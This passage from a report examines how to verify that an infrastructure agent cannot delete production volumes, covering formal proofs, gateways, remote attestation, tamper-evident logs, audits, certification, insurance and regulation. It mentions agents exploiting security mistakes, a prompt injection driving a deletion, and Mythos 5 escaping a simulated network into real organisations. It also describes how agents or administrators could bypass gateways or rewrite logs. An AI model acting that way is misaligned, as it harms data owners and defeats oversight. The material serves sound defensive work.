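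Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most where a good specification already exists, as it does for compilers and proof checkers. For the company's own rules, someone still has to read each statement and check that it is the right one. That can be manageable for a small system. Formalising the policies for Soteria took He and colleagues only a few hours per benchmark, although they had to correct some of the rules later.

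### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply this approach to AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building AI systems with three additional parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and anyone can check this certificate. It can be a proof that something never happens or a limit on its probability.

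Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal verification can't deliver strong guarantees about the physical world any time soon. A proof is about symbols, and its conclusions hold for the world only as far as the symbols match it. The threats that worry people most involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to use it. AI that writes better proofs doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't supply the missing knowledge of the world.

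A digital system with clear boundaries is much easier to model. A storage service, for example, has a limited set of commands, its state is recorded, and people wrote the code that determines what each command does. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is close to a small version of Dalrymple's proposal, with descriptions of the tools as the world model, the contract as the specification and the Airlock's checker as the verifier. Its assumptions are about the tools and the Airlock but not the agent, so people can examine them once and reuse the result for every agent.

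For the accounting company, the answer depends on the property:

| Property | What the world model must include | Prospects for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes no production volume | The volumes, their labels and the effect of every command | Good |
| A migration keeps every row | Both tables and how the database stores a row | Good |
| The company can restore any deleted volume within 48 hours | The snapshots, but also the speed of the hardware and whether staff are available | Partial |
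| No customer misses a payroll because of the agent | How customers use the software, their banks, and what their staff do during an outage | Poor |

Dickson's objection is clearly right about the last row, which is the one customers care about. The company can only choose digital properties that make a missed payroll less likely, and judge for itself how much they help.

The first two rows are harder than they look, because a digital system can have clear boundaries and still surprise its users. Crane didn't know that his token could delete volumes, that the same command would remove the backups he could see, or that the API lacked the 48-hour delay on the website. A world model he had written the day before would probably have been wrong on all three points. But Railway could have looked up, tested or changed each of these software behaviors in an afternoon, and it was in a much better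 position than Crane to write that part of the model.

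## Who could verify the guarantee

Railway could see what its volumeDelete command did, but not the token in PocketOS's files. Crane could see the files but not the code behind the command. Anyone checking a guarantee that this agent couldn't delete production data would have needed both. A verifier is a person or body that examines whether a claimed guarantee holds. For the accounting company's rule A (the maintenance agent never deletes a production volume), a verifier has to find out:

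- whether the written rule matches what the company meant
- whether the software that enforces the rule is correct
- whether the company has installed that software so that the agent can't get around it
- whether the rule has held in operation

### Does the rule match the intention?

The evidence here is the policy, the company's list of volumes with their labels, and a list of every tool that can destroy data. Only the company's staff can fully judge this evidence, because an outsider might notice that two rules conflict but would not know that a volume labelled "archive" holds the only copy of last year's payroll.

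According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a formal policy perfectly matches the written intention only if the two agree on every request in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the written intention is ambiguous and uses terms such as "sensitive" that someone has to define first.

A verifier can check a sample of the policy's decisions. Suppose a manager who hasn't seen the policy decides 60 randomly chosen past requests, and the policy gives the same answer every time. By the rule of three, the two probably disagree on fewer than 5% of such requests. But the sample won't include kinds of requests that nobody has made yet, and the worst disagreements may be among those.

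The verifier should also check that each written rule has a control that enforces it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents. Between 84% and 96% of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the software around the model.

### Is the enforcement software correct?

To check the guarantee, the verifier needs the source code, the theorem, its assumptions and the proof. Anybody who has these files can run a proof checker and get the same answer. Without a proof checker, the company has to trust whoever reviewed the code, and ask how skilled they were and who paid them.

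Someone still has to read the theorem to make sure it isn't empty, as some were in the CompCert translation. The verifier also has to trust the proof checker and confirm that the program in use was built from the source code the proof covers.

### Can the agent get around it?

An owner can start from the agent and search for credentials, but that search can miss a key in a forgotten file. A verifier can also start from the volumes, because the storage service can list the credentials it will accept for a deletion. If it lists three keys and the company can account for only two, rule A isn't guaranteed until somebody finds or revokes the third. The list doesn't show who holds copies of a key, so the two searches work best together.

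The verifier then needs the network settings, the gateway's configuration and the results of attempts to break the rule. A tester inside the agent's sandbox could try to delete a dummy volume labelled "production" through the API, the command line, the website and the deployment system, and every attempt should fail.

Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three frameworks for building agents. All three controlled which tools an agent could see, but none checked the arguments of each call by default. An agent allowed to use delete_volume could therefore pass it any volume's identifier.

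### Remote attestation

A verifier who reads the gateway's source code on Monday doesn't know what is running on Tuesday. Remote attestation lets a computer show an outsider which software it has loaded. It relies on a hash function H, which turns a file into a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. A typical procedure has these steps:

1. As the computer starts, it fingerprints each program before running it.
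2. A security chip combines the fingerprints into one value m, using m_new = H(m_old, H(program)).
3. The verifier sends a random number r that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs r and m together with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compares m with the value for the approved software.

The random number stops anyone from replaying an answer recorded before the software changed. The storage service could run these checks itself and refuse any deletion request that didn't come from the approved gateway.

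*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes a similar check for agents. Each agent would get a short-lived identity tied to claims such as the signature of its current code and model, and other software would validate these claims at every critical operation. For rule A, attesting the gateway is more important than attesting the agent, because the guarantee does not depend on how the model behaves.

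Attestation shows which software the computer loaded but not whether that software is correct, so a faulty gateway can pass. An attacker may also take over an approved program after it starts. If the fingerprints cover the gateway but not its policy file, a gateway with an empty policy also passes. To connect attestation to a proof, somebody has to compile the proved source code and check that the resulting program's fingerprint matches the attested one.

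### Has it held in operation?

The evidence from operation is mostly logs, and the company being checked usually keeps them. A hash chain makes them harder to alter. Each entry stores

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

so changing or removing entry 400 of 1,000 leaves entry 401 with the wrong fingerprint. That stops an agent that can edit single entries. It doesn't stop an administrator who controls the whole log and can recalculate everything from entry 400 onwards, and Shah and Kathrotia exclude such an operator from what their design protects against. One remedy is to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every hour, after which the company can rewrite at most the last hour unnoticed. The Agent Flight Recorder, a logging system they describe, can post its fingerprints to a public ledger.

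A chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. For rule A, the verifier can look for such actions by comparing the gateway's log with the storage service's own. Any deletion in the service's log that doesn't match one the gateway allowed went around the gateway. The gateway's log should also count how often the agent has used each approval, because an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash may act on the same approval several times.

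Shah and Kathrotia tested how much a log needs to contain. Their software records every point at which information moves, for example when an agent saves something to memory or restores an earlier state. They ran 240 simulated tasks and planted faults in half of them:

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Faulty runs traced to the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing format | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 16.7% |
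| Every transfer of information | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The same people chose both the faults and the records meant to catch them, so a real investigation would probably go less well. Recording took little storage or time, averaging 524 bytes per entry and typically taking less than a tenth of a millisecond. Complete logs of tool calls and deletions are enough to establish whether the agent broke rule A, while the fuller record is for finding out why.

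If the gateway has never refused a request, the verifier can't tell from its log whether it is able to, so the verifier should send forbidden test requests from time to time. Checking rule E (the company can restore the earlier state within 48 hours) requires recovery drills. In each drill, somebody deletes a copy of a randomly chosen volume, and staff who had no warning restore it. The verifier times them and compares the restored rows with the originals. A successful drill shows that recovery worked from that state on that day, which is less than rule E requires but much better evidence than an untested backup.

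### Who is in a position to check?

| Verifier | Access | Skill | Incentive | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model and its tests, but not customers' credentials | Strong on model behaviour | Wants to sell the model and avoid scandals | Usually limited by contract |
| Platform provider | Its own code, logs and list of valid keys | Knows exactly what its commands do | May play down faults in its own design | Usually limited by contract |
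| Deploying company | Its own settings, staff and intentions | Often little experience with proofs | Suffers the loss, but wants the agent working | Answers to its customers |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the client shows it | Good at checking controls, and rarely at reading theorems | The client pays and can choose someone else | For negligent work, within limits |
| Standards body | Documents, not deployments | Broad | Wants companies to adopt its standard | Practically none |
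| Government institute | Models, by agreement or by law | Strong on testing advanced models | Public safety, under political pressure | Answers to government more than to customers |
| Insurer | Applications and past claims | Pricing losses | Pays for mistakes, but earns from selling cover | Claims, up to the policy's limit |

For rule A, the platform provider and the deploying company hold nearly all the evidence, and each has a reason to judge itself leniently. An independent auditor is therefore most useful for trying to bypass the gateway and for comparing the two sets of logs. The model developer can contribute little, because even a good report on the model's behaviour doesn't cover where the company keeps its keys.

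Finding the step that caused a loss doesn't settle who should pay for it. According to an analysis of teams of people and agents cited by Shah and Kathrotia, no way of assigning responsibility meets four basic requirements at once when the team's combined autonomy passes a certain threshold and its members' actions feed back on one another. The accounting company would do better to agree with its platform in advance on who would pay for a loss.

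### NIST and the UK institute

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is doing the most visible public work on agents' identities and security. Since an executive order in September 2026, US agencies have had to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIST's AI centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to be industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems.

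Much of this work is still at the stage of collecting ideas. In January 2026 the centre asked the public for information about securing agents (Federal Register, 2026). In February it started an initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The same month, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, how to keep tamper-proof logs, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's approval. They plan to produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

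The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST followed it with a series of blog posts, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system operating it, because shared credentials make it hard to tell who did what. Separate credentials would have helped at PocketOS, where the token identified only an account.

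NIST also plans to adapt its catalogue of security controls to single-agent and multi-agent systems. In October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both adaptations as proposals, and the only outline available for download was for predictive AI.

The most concrete document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It is meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It recommends least privilege, a monitored gateway for network access, recovery drills and independent auditors. It also advises designers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes.

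These architectural measures resemble what rule A needs. But all ten practices are voluntary, and they don't specify a property that must hold or the evidence that would establish it. The document also defines a "control incident" as an agent's uninstructed action, which leaves out prompt injection. If a hidden instruction made the maintenance agent delete a production volume, the deletion would break rule A but wouldn't count primarily as a control incident.

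The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models. During one test, Mythos 5 went beyond a simulated network and affected real organisations. Such tests can reveal dangerous abilities that no customer could find alone. But the institute isn't a regulator and doesn't certify how companies install agents.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has legal force, but its duties for high-risk systems haven't started to apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

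Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep automatic logs, let people oversee and stop the system, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. A reference monitor could help providers meet these duties, but the Act doesn't require one, or a formal proof. An agent that maintains servers for accounting software probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

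### AIUC-1 and insurance

In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1, a certification for agents. It has more than 50 controls and involves an annual audit and quarterly technical tests, according to Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC's staff first help the customer close any gaps. They then test the agent for faults such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls, and an accredited auditor such as Schellman examines the evidence. BSI, another auditor, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

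The requirement closest to rule A is myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, under which outside experts must check at least every three months whether the agent's tool calls can take unauthorized actions or reach restricted information. A good tester might well find a way around the accounting company's gateway, but passing the test shows only that the tester didn't find one. The requirement also doesn't demand a monitor that every action must pass through.

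Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools. The accounting company could certify its customer-service chatbot and advertise the certificate even if no one had examined its maintenance agent. He advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

His larger concern is AIUC's incentives. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that goes with them. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies that issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that it would lose money if agents it had certified caused losses. Insurance Journal (2025) describes the insurance as liability cover for both AI vendors and their customers. In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist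 compared the scheme to car insurance, where drivers get better terms for having airbags and anti-lock brakes.

The reply is partly right, but it is weaker for the losses that matter most here. Car insurers learn from huge numbers of ordinary accidents, whereas an insurer of agents might collect premiums for years before the first lost database showed that its tests were too lenient. One faulty model could then lead to claims from many customers in the same week. An insurer can also profit from covering an agent that occasionally destroys a company's records if the premiums are high enough, so a low premium isn't evidence that the agent will never do so.

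### Aviation and industrial control

Safety engineers ask for more evidence when a failure could do more harm. DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept for aircraft software, has five levels. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and people independent of the developers must verify 30 of them. Level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, has 26 objectives, two of them verified independently. Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has no objectives.

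The tests get stricter too. Suppose the accounting company's gateway refuses a deletion if the volume is in production or has no snapshot. Level B would require at least one test in which the gateway refuses a deletion and one in which it allows a deletion. Engineers could meet this requirement with two requests, one for a production volume with a snapshot, which the gateway refuses, and one for a test volume with a snapshot, which it allows. Both tests would pass even if a bug made the gateway ignore snapshots. Level A also requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so the engineers would need a third request, for a test volume without a snapshot, which would expose the bug.

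IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, also requires a more independent assessor as the risk rises. An independent person may be enough at the lowest safety integrity level (SIL), but the highest, SIL 4, requires an independent organisation and carries the strongest recommendation for formal methods. Neither standard requires a proof for everything dangerous, and both rely heavily on a careful process. Under a supplement to DO-178C, developers can use proofs in place of some tests.

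The schemes for AI agents mostly lack this link between possible damage and evidence. The EU AI Act sorts systems by risk, but largely by what people use them for, so an agent's power to delete the only copy of a database has little effect on its classification. The accounting company could set its own levels based on the worst loss it calculated. A quick check of the token would be enough for an agent that can destroy $2,000 of staging data, but an agent that can reach $602,000 of data and accounts should have an attested gateway, an independent attempt to bypass it, and regular recovery drills.

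### Should evaluators need a licence?

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the draft, AI evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic promised to revise the wording that would override some state laws.

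The main argument for licensing evaluators is that a developer who chooses and pays its own evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Zeltser describes this problem in SOC 2, an established security audit, where firms compete for repeat business and some promise that the audit will be "fast and easy". A licensing authority could set minimum skills and forbid financial ties to the developer. It could also revoke a careless evaluator's licence, which would give evaluators a reason to be careful even when a client prefers leniency.

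Opponents of licensing evaluators can point out that few people are qualified to evaluate advanced AI, and that the methods change so fast that an exam written this year could be out of date next year. A large auditing firm could afford a licence more easily than a small research group could. A government that issues licences could also threaten an evaluator whose findings embarrass it. Kvist told Fortune that top-down regulation is hard to get right, though he thought that voluntary commitments by AI companies weren't enough.

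Licensing alone doesn't remove conflicts of interest. The US aviation regulator authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people.

An evaluator's licence probably matters most when outsiders can't check the evidence themselves. If a conclusion rests on interviews and private test results, they have to trust the evaluator, and a licence gives them some reason to. The licence matters much less when the evidence is a published proof or an attested fingerprint, because anyone can repeat the check. A law could let anyone carry out evaluations but require a licence for those used to permit something dangerous. Little would change for the accounting company either way, because a licensed evaluator of Anthropic's models still wouldn't look for stray keys on the company's laptops.

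### Checking again after a change

Everything a verifier has established applies to the system as it was that day. How much of it needs repeating depends on what changed:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new model | Attempts to get around the gateway, the calibration of any judge, and all measured failure rates |
| A new tool | Whether it can destroy data, and whether the rules cover it |
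| A new version of a tool | Its contract, and any proof that relies on it |
| A wider permission | The worst loss, and every rule that limits the permission |
| A narrower permission | Recovery |
| A new version of the gateway | The proof, the fingerprint and the forbidden test requests |

Rule A's guarantee should still hold if a new model behaves worse than the old one. But it depends on the agent being unable to break the gateway, and a more capable model may find a weakness that the old one missed.

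Narrowing a permission is usually safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that if enforcement is correct and unchanged, a smaller set of permitted actions still excludes everything the larger set excluded. This reasoning applies to rules such as A, but not to rule E, which depends on the restore command staying available.

Changing a permission also affects work already under way. Zhou and Zhang point out that an operation can remain queued after its approval has ended, and that a sub-agent may carry on after its parent has changed the plan. If a supervisor withdraws permission to delete volume 17, the company has to cancel any queued deletion of it or check the permission again at the moment of deletion.

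Fixed schedules don't fit these changes well. A company may update its agent's tools every day, but AIUC-1 requires tests every quarter, and Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The EU AI Act fits better because it requires providers to reassess a high-risk system after substantially modifying it. A certificate could list the fingerprints of the model, the gateway, the policy and the tool definitions, and lapse as soon as any of them changed. Software could then recheck the proofs and resend the forbidden requests within minutes, and people would reread only the rules and theorems that had changed.

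A guarantee is harder to verify when it depends on tools that other companies host. ETDI, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, has providers sign each version of a tool's definition, so an agent's owner can notice a new one. The signature shows who published the definition, but not whether the code behind it still does the same thing, since a provider can change that code without publishing anything. Unless the provider offers attestation, the accounting company can only keep testing, for example by using the gateway's own key to delete a dummy volume every morning and checking that the volume's backups are still there.
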